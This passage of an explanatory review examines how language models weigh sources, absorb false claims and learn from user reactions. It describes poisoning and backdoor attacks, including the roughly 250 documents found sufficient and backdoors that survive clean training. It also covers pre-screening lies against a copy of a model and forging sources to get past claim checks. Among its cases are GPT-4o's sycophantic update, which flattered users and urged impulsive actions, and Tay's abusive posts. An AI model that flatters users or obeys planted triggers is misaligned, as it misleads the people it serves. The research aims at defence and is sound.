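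The models could partly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. When the researchers asked for a rating first, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings. But the changes in the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, so they made limited use of those judgments. Larger and newer models were better at rejecting figures that would move their answers further from the truth, but no better at weighing sources. GPT-5 was among the newest models tested, so current ones may do better.

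Models also sometimes fail to ignore a source when explicitly told to. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two sources and disregard the unreliable one, and every model tested failed at least some of the time.

### Learning which sources to trust

A prompt can at least include its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out that in ordinary training, models process all text as equivalent. A model might still learn that some kinds of text are more useful than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with sources the model had no prior information about.

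1. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced every name with a random alias such as "xyz".
2. They wrote definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of six characters.
3. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on answered questions, each as a separate text. After the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person named, so xyz was a queen. After the unreliable tag, they never did.
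4. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage had no questions, so only the tag hinted at whether a definition was right.
5. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model applied the new definitions to other questions more when they carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, with essentially the same training loss. The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and averaged 20 runs with different tags and aliases. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters.

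The methods described earlier used an outer training loop to teach a model how to learn. Here the model gained that ability through ordinary gradient steps, which is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit. They also found the effect in other language models, in a small transformer trained from scratch and in an image classifier.

The researchers also included a third tag that the model had never seen before the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this unknown tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The model had clearly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but the evidence that it gave extra weight to the reliable one is weaker.

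The tag's record mattered too. When the tag was unrelated to whether a definition was right, the model ignored it. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on answers that showed which definitions were true. A source could therefore build up a good record and then use it to get a model to believe a lie.

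The researchers suggest that the first stage changes how much a gradient step on one text helps the model with another. The steps for a definition and for its matching questions pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on that definition. Learning the definition would then also move the model towards the right answers. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as this theory predicts, but they also lowered all the scores, so the test is inconclusive. The effect also depended on the name coming last in the definition, and nobody has shown it in the kind of data that developers use to train real models.

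### Agreement is not the same as truth

The model learned which tags marked reliable text from how well the tagged text agreed with other training text, and it can learn this from ordinary features of writing too. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people, with one version of each person's life in one style and a different version in another. The table shows how often the trained model gave a higher probability to the version in the first style.

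| Comparison | First style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |

Larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. Style and spelling are sensible cues, but anyone can imitate a newspaper's style and use a spelling checker.

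Li and colleagues then tested where such preferences come from. They attached the names of invented newspapers to conflicting biographies and added neutral texts that supported one version or the other. When both groups of newspapers had equal support, the model had no preference. When most of the neutral texts supported one group, the model came to prefer that group, including on people the neutral texts didn't cover. Changing the balance could also cancel or reverse preferences the model had learned in its original training.

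The model's estimate of a source's reliability therefore reflects how often the source agrees with the rest of the data more than how often it is right. These match when most of the data are true and mistakes are scattered, but differ when a mistake is widespread. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could give unreliable sources enough apparent support for the model to trust them.

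Developers can label sources to make them easier for a model to tell apart. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes putting each document's web address in front of its text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary training with 33% less data. The addresses were left out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents by source. Such labels let a model associate a reputation with each source, but that reputation still depends on the data.

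### How many false documents are enough?

If a model trusts claims because many sources agree on them, an attacker might try to fake that agreement. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added small numbers of documents designed to cause bad output in one unusual circumstance.

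The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share. Further training on clean text did gradually weaken the effect.

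The figure of 250 does not apply to every kind of false belief. Clean text almost never mentions the unusual circumstance, so it probably offers little to contradict the poisoned documents. A lie about a familiar subject, however, conflicts with what the model has already read. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to treat a false fact as true typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and found that its rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The numbers are only roughly comparable because these experiments measured belief in different ways. Still, they fit the role of the prior in Bayes' rule.

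Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affected a model's predictions of clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the share of corrupted text. An attacker needs a lot of text to make a model worse at everything, but may need very little for a narrow aim.

Later training does not reliably remove what an attacker planted. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After clean training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%, which suggests larger models are easier to clean. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a different planted effect survived clean training in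 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

The dependence on number is a problem for a model that learns from its users. A million honest conversations about other subjects would not necessarily protect it from a few hundred dishonest ones about a subject that nobody else mentions. The system would have to block those claims before the model learns them.

### Five checks on a stream of claims

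In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested several ways for a model to tell which claims to believe. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they repeated the main comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They froze the original weights and trained a LoRA adapter.

The model received short claims in groups of 16. They included 400 true facts about 120 invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which the model could not have known. In most tests, lies made up 30% of the new facts and lies combined. Half the lies contradicted real facts that the model knew, and half gave wrong details about the invented people. Some experiments added 100 legitimate updates, which also changed facts the model knew but which the experiment treated as true.

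Five checks could decide whether the model learned a claim:

1. Surprise selects claims whose answers the model does not already predict. It is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of the answer, and the claim qualifies if the result is above 1. For a one-token answer, that means a probability below 0.37.
2. The conflict check asks the original model for its own answer to the same prompt. It computes a gap, the surprise of the claim minus the surprise of the model's own answer, and holds the claim back if the gap is 6 or more. For one-token answers, the claim must then be at least 400 times less likely than the model's own answer.
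3. A judge reads the claim, along with a trusted source where one exists, and answers true or false.
4. The evidence route rescues a claim that the conflict check has held back, if a trusted source states the same thing. Such a claim does not need the judge's approval.
5. A regression test runs after the model has trained on a group of claims. It looks for damage to other knowledge and, if it finds any, restores the previous adapter.

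The regression test uses up to 200 known facts, in batches of 25. For each fact, damage means the fall in the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. After n facts, the program computes

score = (0.203 / variance of the damage) × (total damage − n × 0.5475)

The constants come from runs without lies. Normal learning could cause average damage of up to about 0.446, and the test is designed to detect a further 0.203. The threshold of 0.5475 is halfway between normal and harmful damage. A score of 2.77 or more triggers a rollback, and a score of −1.56 or less lets the update stay. If the score is between these limits, the test continues with more facts. For example, if the average damage is 0.65 and the variance is 0.5, the score is 1.04 after 25 facts, 2.08 after 50 and 3.12 after 75, when the test stops and rolls back the update.

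### Surprise selects lies as readily as news

When a model learned every surprising claim, it learned 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts and 68% to 86% of the lies about invented people. A lie that contradicts a known fact is surprising almost by definition, so this rule doesn't exclude it.

Metales and Grabenheinrich trained another copy on a random choice of claims, with the same number of claims from each group. It absorbed 89% of the lies about known facts, about 11 percentage points less than the copy trained on surprising claims. In both cases, about 255 of every 1,000 training claims were lies, the same proportion as in the stream. Selecting by surprise didn't change that proportion because true news is surprising too. It did some harm, but the larger problem is that it doesn't protect the model from lies.

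These figures come from comparing the probabilities of possible answers. When the researchers let the model answer freely, it stated none of the lies about known facts before training and 98% of them afterward. It repeated both lies and truths much less often when the researchers reworded the question.

### What the model's own answers can detect

The conflict check addresses a weakness of surprise, which does not distinguish a contradiction from an unfamiliar name. The next table applies the check's formula to four invented claims with one-token answers.

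| Claim | Probability of the model's own answer | Probability of the claim | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.8 | Held back |
| True change to a known fact | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.8 | Held back |
| True fact about a stranger | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.6 | Passes |
| Lie about a stranger | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.6 | Passes |

The gap separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, but it can't separate true claims from false ones about either. The experimental results closely match this. The researchers measured separation with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 in the three models for lies about known facts against true new facts. It was 0.49 to 0.50 for lies about invented people, and 0.53 for lies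 about known facts against legitimate updates.

With the threshold at 6, the check held back 76% of the lies about known facts and 27% of the true new facts. Without a judge, it reduced belief in lies about known facts to 24%. An even simpler signal, the original model's confidence in its own answer, worked about as well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88, even though it doesn't depend on the claim at all. So the check mostly detects that a claim is about a subject the model already knows.

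The check has to use the original model. When the researchers computed the gap with the updated model in a pilot, they held back 46% of the true claims, because the model had become overconfident in patterns it had just learned. Using the original model avoids this, but if its training taught it something false, the check will block the correction.

An attacker with a copy of the model can also test lies in advance and submit only those with small gaps. About 23% of the lies about known facts passed this test, and those were 4.4 times as likely to get past both the conflict check and a real judge.

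### Why the regression test did not filter lies

Metales and Grabenheinrich built the regression test as their main safeguard, and they describe its result as a disappointment. When the judge was right 70% of the time, lies made up 15.3% of the learned claims without the test and 14.7% with it. The test reduced the number of lies only by reducing how much the model learned, and the share of new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%.

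One reason is that each group of claims contains both truths and lies, and a rollback discards them together. The other is that a lie about one subject barely changed the answers about unrelated subjects, and the test examined only those. By contrast, the contradictory facts described earlier severely damaged GPT-2. The training here penalized moving away from the original model's answers, which may have limited such damage. A test built from questions close to each new claim might do better, but the researchers did not try one.

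### A judge passes on its errors

The researchers first simulated judges that were right 60% to 90% of the time. The share of lies the model absorbed matched the share the judge approved almost exactly, so the method's safety depended on the judge. With a perfect judge, the model learned 86% of the new facts and kept 98% of its old ones, so the learning method itself worked well.

The share of learned claims that are false depends on both the judge's accuracy and the share of incoming claims that are lies. Suppose a judge approves 90% of truths and 10% of lies. If a tenth of the incoming claims are lies, about 1% of the approved claims will be false. If half are lies, 10% will be false, and if nine-tenths are lies, 50% will be. An attacker can therefore defeat a good judge by sending more lies, without making any of them more convincing.

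The researchers also tested two real language models as judges, Phi4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Each judged about 3,300 claims. They were told in the prompt that any source shown was correct. The table gives the share of claims they approved.

| Type of claim | Phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
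| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update without a source | 4% | 1% |

These judges approved few lies, but they also rejected every true new fact that lacked a source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, behaved similarly. It approved about 1% of the lies and almost none of the truths without a source, so the model relying on its judgments could learn only 51% of the new facts.

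The fifth row is the most troubling because both judges rejected most legitimate updates even though they were given the correct source. In terms of Bayes' rule, they gave too much weight to their prior and too little to the source. A second language model is a poor check on outdated knowledge if it learned the same outdated facts.

The checks also do not fail independently. The conflict check would have caught 77% of all lies about known facts, but only 62% of those the two judges approved. The sample had just 28 different lies, so the researchers treat this as weak evidence. If it holds up, multiplying the error rates of two checks would make the combination look safer than it is.

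### Evidence works until somebody forges it

A lie about a known fact and a true change to it can have the same prior, so a model can tell them apart only with outside evidence, which the evidence route supplies. The next table shows the results for the smallest model when half the claims had a trusted source and a simulated judge was right 90% of the time.

| Checks | Lies about known facts believed | Lies about invented people believed | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
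|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 100% | 79% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 18% | 16% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| The same, with conflict check | 7% | 12% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| The same, with evidence route | 9% | 14% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

The conflict check blocked most updates. The evidence route recovered about half of the blocked updates, in line with the share of claims that had sources. When every claim had a source, the model learned 98% of the updates. The last column improves partly because the evidence route lets in more truths. The model believed slightly more lies with the route than without it, even though no lies entered through the route.

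With real judges, the route raised the share of updates learned from 19% to 47% with Phi4 and from 23% to 46% with Llama 3.2. It also reduced the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims from 23 to 9 with Phi4 and from 21 to 5 with Llama 3.2.

In all these experiments, the researchers assumed that an attacker could not plant a source. When they supplied matching false sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. With false sources for 30% of them, the model believed 29% of the lies about known facts, up from 8%. The number of lies per 1,000 learned claims reached 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone, so the evidence route raised the share of lies, which it had lowered in every earlier setting. Outdated sources caused a milder problem. When 30% of the sources for updates still gave the old facts, the model learned 48% of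 the updates, down from 63%.

The main patterns held in all three models, but none was larger than 3 billion parameters. The claims were single facts with short answers, and the lies came from a standard dataset or a program. The attacker adapted only in the test of screened lies. Persuasive lies written for a particular judge would be a harder test. The study did not compare learning the claims in the weights with looking them up in a document store.

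### Claims with no source and no contradiction

No check in the study could determine whether a new, unsourced claim was true if it concerned something the model had never encountered. Such a claim contradicted no earlier answer, and real judges refused it whether it was true or false. A company's assistant would receive many claims like this. If a customer says that a small supplier has changed its opening hours, the model may have no record of the earlier hours and no document to check.

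Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping such claims in an erasable memory until enough independent sources confirm them. They borrow the standard from the study of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad. Hadith scholars give the highest standing to a report passed down through so many separate chains of people that they could not plausibly have agreed on a lie. The proposal counts chains rather than reports because a copied report adds no evidence.

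Under Bayes' rule, this could work quickly. With the source described at the start of this section, one report raises a prior of 0.01 to 0.16, two independent reports raise it to 0.78, and three to 0.99. But the calculation assumes the reports are independent. If one person controls all three accounts, the probability should still be at most 0.16, and a learner that sees only the text of the reports can't tell whether they are independent. The researchers have not tested the idea.

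## Can a model learn from its users' reactions?

People react to most of what an assistant does by thanking it, complaining, asking again or leaving. Developers get these reactions for free, and the reactions come from real tasks. They can also contain information the model lacked, such as the error message from code it wrote. A model could use them to improve without anyone labelling its answers.

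A user's reaction reflects what they thought or chose to express, and it may not show whether the work was right. Polite people thank an assistant for trying. Others approve of an answer because it flatters them or because they can't see what is wrong with it, and a few want the model to misbehave.

Even sincere thanks can be weak evidence of success if the assistant rarely succeeds. Suppose users thank it after 60% of successes and 20% of failures. If it succeeds half the time, 75% of the attempts they thank it for are successes. If it succeeds a tenth of the time, only 25% are. Training on those mostly failed attempts may make it succeed less often, which would make later thanks even weaker evidence.

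### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter in March 2016. The company withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a weakness in the system. Tay posted some of the messages because users had told it to repeat them, so the episode is better evidence of how fast hostile users find a weakness than of how any particular learning method behaves.

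On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Although nobody had attacked the model, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that this behaviour was unacceptable. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

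User ratings were one suspected cause. The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal is often useful, but user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

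User approval also influenced the decision to release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it based on those results and later called this the wrong decision. Users' preference for agreeable answers could have raised both the reward in training and the score in the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

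### A small agent that trains every night

OpenAI's update was a single round of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns from its own work every night for weeks or months. The study followed 127 simulated "lives", each a separate run of up to a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent reads a request, searches and buys a product. Each day had four steps.

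1. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, attempts 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
3. At night, the program trains a LoRA adapter on the new lessons and recent old ones, up to the latest 150 training examples. The original weights stay frozen.
4. In the morning, the agent takes an exam of 50 fixed tasks that it never trains on. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well its purchases match the requests.

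The first experiment compared several judges, with five lives for each. The oracle uses the true outcome and accepts any attempt that earns at least half the full reward, and Kongsilp calls the rest failures. No deployed system has an oracle, so it serves as an upper bound. The stated verdict is also idealized, because it is given the kind of reaction the simulated user chose and so never misreads it. The table shows average exam scores.

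| Judge | What it sees | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's intended verdict | – | 42 |
| The agent itself | Its own steps and purchase | 55 | 27 |
| The agent itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the reaction | 45 | 23 |
| No learning | – | – | 14 |

An agent that judged itself learned almost as fast as one with the oracle, then lost most of what it had gained. One of its ten lives crashed early, and the other nine all scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. In a further test, five agents that judged themselves with the user's words reached an average of 52 around day 6. By day 14 they were back at their starting average of 15. After a year they averaged 5, while the single oracle life in that test still scored 61.

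Kongsilp also tried adapter designs meant to protect old learning, such as one that froze each adapter after two days and added a new one. All four designs scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 but between 26 and 38 on day 14. This kind of protection doesn't keep out bad lessons. Retries may explain part of the difference between the oracle and the other judges. With the other judges, the agent got one retry after a rejected attempt, and the program also trained it to prefer a successful retry to the failed attempt. The oracle lives had no retries.

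The skill was also very simple. The agent mostly learned to press "Buy Now", and that was mostly what it lost in the collapsed lives. Before any learning, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of its 15 steps. With the oracle, it bought something on 99% of them by day 14, but the quality of its purchases barely changed, from 67 points out of 100 before training to 63 after. A subtler skill might respond differently to good and bad lessons.

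### Telling a verdict from good manners

Since the agent could not judge itself, Kongsilp built a separate judge that scores each attempt from the user's reaction. The judge is a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B with its own adapter, and it stays frozen throughout a life, so the agent's training can't alter it. Its input is the user's request, the user's next move and the user's words, but never what the agent did. It gives a score of 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong) or 0 (wrong), or it marks the reaction as unclear. The agent learns from attempts that score 100, and at half weight from those that score 80.

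The original version learned from satisfaction labels on real conversations. Kongsilp tested it with a simulated user who reacted plainly and said "perfect" only when the purchase was fully correct. The agents learned from at most seven lessons in 14 days, yet four of the five finished with scores between 34 and 59. The average score was 40, compared with 62 for the oracle and 16 for agents that judged themselves with the user's words.

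Kongsilp then made the user more realistic. This user might complain, answer vaguely, move on without comment or give up politely, depending on the outcome and on a randomly chosen personality. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, wrote the user's words. A new version of the reader was trained on the judgements of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Two lives reached 55 and 57 by day 14, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of those three, a shopper asked for size 6.5 loafers under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper warmly thanked it for trying and left. The reader scored this reaction 100, so the failed attempt became a lesson. Each of the three collapsed lives had learned from between one and three such attempts on its first night.

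The next version works in two steps. It first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, then scores only the clear verdicts. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, settling for less, silence and moving on without a word don't count as clear verdicts. Kongsilp ran both versions on 2,622 recorded reactions. The older version counted 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, and the newer one counted 1.0%. The newer version also missed more real approval, as the share of plain acceptances counted as success fell from 70% to 59%.

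This comparison somewhat favours the two-question reader, because Kongsilp built that reader after seeing the earlier failure. Its labelling guide also includes an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's farewell. Under the new guide, the larger Qwen3-32B still classed about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, although it had written them itself.

With the two-question reader, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth learned from a single give-up on its first night and stayed at 0. The other four later fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then they were no better than agents that judged themselves, while the oracle lives still averaged 62.

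The fade may have come from repeating too few examples too often. In those four lives, the reader supplied about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 from the oracle. Training was limited to 150 examples, or roughly 40 to 50 shopping attempts, so an oracle lesson stayed in training for two or three nights, while a lesson from the reader could stay for about three weeks. Bad lessons do not seem to explain the fade, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those lives were failures. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests limiting an oracle to two lessons a day to find out.

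### How much harm one bad lesson does

Kongsilp pooled the 97 shopping lives that had learned at least once in their first 14 days. Lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean exactly reversed rankings). Without the oracle lives, which had no failures and always did well, the correlation was −0.61.

The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because an agent that has collapsed produces only failures, so any lesson it then takes comes from a failure. The first night gives better evidence because every agent starts at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the 13 that did not, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. These agents took at most six lessons on the first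 night, so one failure could make up most of the training. A developer could reduce the risk by waiting for more lessons before the first update, but two of five lives still collapsed when Kongsilp tried waiting for five lessons.

### When the customer cannot see the result

The WebShop user always knew what the agent had bought, but customers often know less about what an agent has done. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent changes flight bookings, shop orders and phone plans in a database that the customer never sees. Kongsilp first collected 292 conversations from agents that had not learned anything, and gave the endings to the two-question reader. The reader found 34 clear approvals, 20 of which followed failures. In those 20, the customers had thanked the agent sincerely because they did not know it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule.

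In the retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. At those rates, an agent that succeeds 11% of the time would get about as many approvals for failures as for successes. Approval was misleading in the airline tasks, where it followed 6% of successes and 30% of failures. This may be partly because the right answer in some airline tasks is a refusal, and a customer has little reason to thank an agent for refusing.

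Agents of two sizes then practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, but never telecom tasks. The table gives the percentage of exam tasks they completed on the first and last days. Each row covers three lives.

| Judge and model size | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 1.7 billion | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| Reader, 1.7 billion | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
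| Oracle, 0.6 billion | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| Reader, 0.6 billion | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

With the reader, 80% of the lessons were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. The larger agent's performance collapsed on the airline tasks, while the smaller agent's changed little on the tasks it practised. Reading the reactions better could not fix this, because the customers' words contained no information about the failures.

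The oracle's lessons were all correct, but the agents still got much worse at telecom tasks. About three-quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. Learning only from successes may narrow a model towards what it already does well. But the exams were small, and Kongsilp treats changes under about 10 points as noise. The experiment also had no control group of agents that didn't learn, so the final scores can only be compared with the starting scores.

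### The next message as hindsight

A thank-you shows at most that a whole attempt went well, but a complaint often identifies what was wrong, and a model that reads the complaint can usually write a better answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train models. The method resembles the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher copy sees the user's next message instead of an expert's answer.

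1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The program gives the same model the request again, together with the user's reply, and asks how probable each token of the original answer now is.
3. For each token, it computes a signal: ln(probability with the reply / probability without it).
4. A gradient step raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers it for those with a negative one.

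In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?" The model answers "YES" but adds a needless sentence, and the user objects. The table applies the formula with invented probabilities.

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The comma gets the strongest signal because the answer should have stopped there. A single thumbs-down would have penalised the correct "YES" along with the rest of the answer.

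Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. The conversations came from a curated collection and were chosen for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. The researchers also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

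| Benchmark | Before | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they appear on all five tests when the conversations contain feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on maths and coding. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on the logged answers without the users' reactions, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older models had written those answers.

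The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user preferred short, casual answers for beginners, and a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, so real people might be harder to satisfy.

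Messages unrelated to the answer cause little learning. When a user requested an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the question barely changed the probabilities, so the learning signal was close to zero. Moving on to a new task therefore does not count as strong approval. A polite farewell after a failure is harder to learn from, because the model would have to infer a complaint that the user did not make.

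Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not "distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". A user could reward evasive or harmful answers over many conversations, and the model would adapt as quickly as it does to an honest user. Users can also use feedback to plant false facts, so the method needs the checks on claims described in the previous section. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that tells the model how to interpret a reply, but only as a possibility.

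### What a reaction supports, and where it applies

A single message may mix a correction, a personal preference and a new request. Suppose a customer asks for an office's opening hours in one sentence, gets three sentences, and replies: "I asked for one sentence. Use the 24-hour clock. And will it rain tomorrow?" Training on the whole reply could teach the model to use the 24-hour clock for everybody. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present a method called SLIFT that splits a reply into parts and compares each part with the original task:

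- **Fix.** Every fully correct answer to the task must have this property. The one-sentence limit is a Fix.
- **Spec.** Some correct answers have the property and others don't. The 24-hour clock is a Spec, short for a condition-specific refinement.
- **Null.** The part gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. The question about rain is a Null.

The frozen model does this sorting itself. SLIFT then trains two separate LoRA adapters, making no update from Nulls. The Generalist learns from Fixes, using the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues but showing the teacher only the Fixes. A second term in its loss keeps its predictions close to the frozen model's. The Specialist learns from Specs. It takes a task and the Generalist's answer as input, and outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction. After APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once.

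This is the problem of scope again, and the Specialist has to solve it without receiving any feedback. It must learn from past cases to judge whether a refinement suits a new task and whether the answer already includes it.

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. They separately trained it on 15,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. The table shows average MemoryBench scores out of 100 for two models.

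| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Hindsight from the whole reply | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Six methods that searched past conversations or kept a separate memory all scored lower on average than the untrained model. The two that only searched were less than half a point lower, but the four memory systems were about 2 to 6 points lower, a gap as large as SLIFT's gains. Like the banking agents discussed earlier, these methods keep the model's weights frozen, but they were tested on new tasks, while the banking agents repeated the same ones.

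Removing parts of SLIFT lowered the Ministral model's scores. Sending both Fixes and Specs to the Generalist lowered the MemoryBench average from 53.2 to 51.1, and sorting Fixes from Specs without looking at the original task lowered it to 50.7. Without KEEP examples, which show when to leave an answer alone, the Specialist's changes reduced the instruction-following score on IFEval from 69.7% to 57.6%. In the full system, the Specialist changed fewer than a fifth of the answers on each test, and none on MMLU-Pro.

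Training on real conversations helped less on new requests of the same kind, raising the Ministral model's win rate against the logged answers by only about one point. One likely reason is that the real feedback was less useful. Using another language model as the annotator, Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. They counted feedback as usable if it was relevant, specific, actionable, and informative about what was wrong. Results with simulated users, including most of those in this section, may therefore overstate what real users can teach a model.

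SLIFT avoids one of the traps in Kongsilp's experiments, because thanking an assistant for its effort doesn't describe any property of a correct answer and should count as a Null. But a customer who can't see a mistake won't ask for a Fix, so the model would learn nothing about it. The sorting also decides only how widely a request should apply, not whether the user is right.

### Products that retrain within hours

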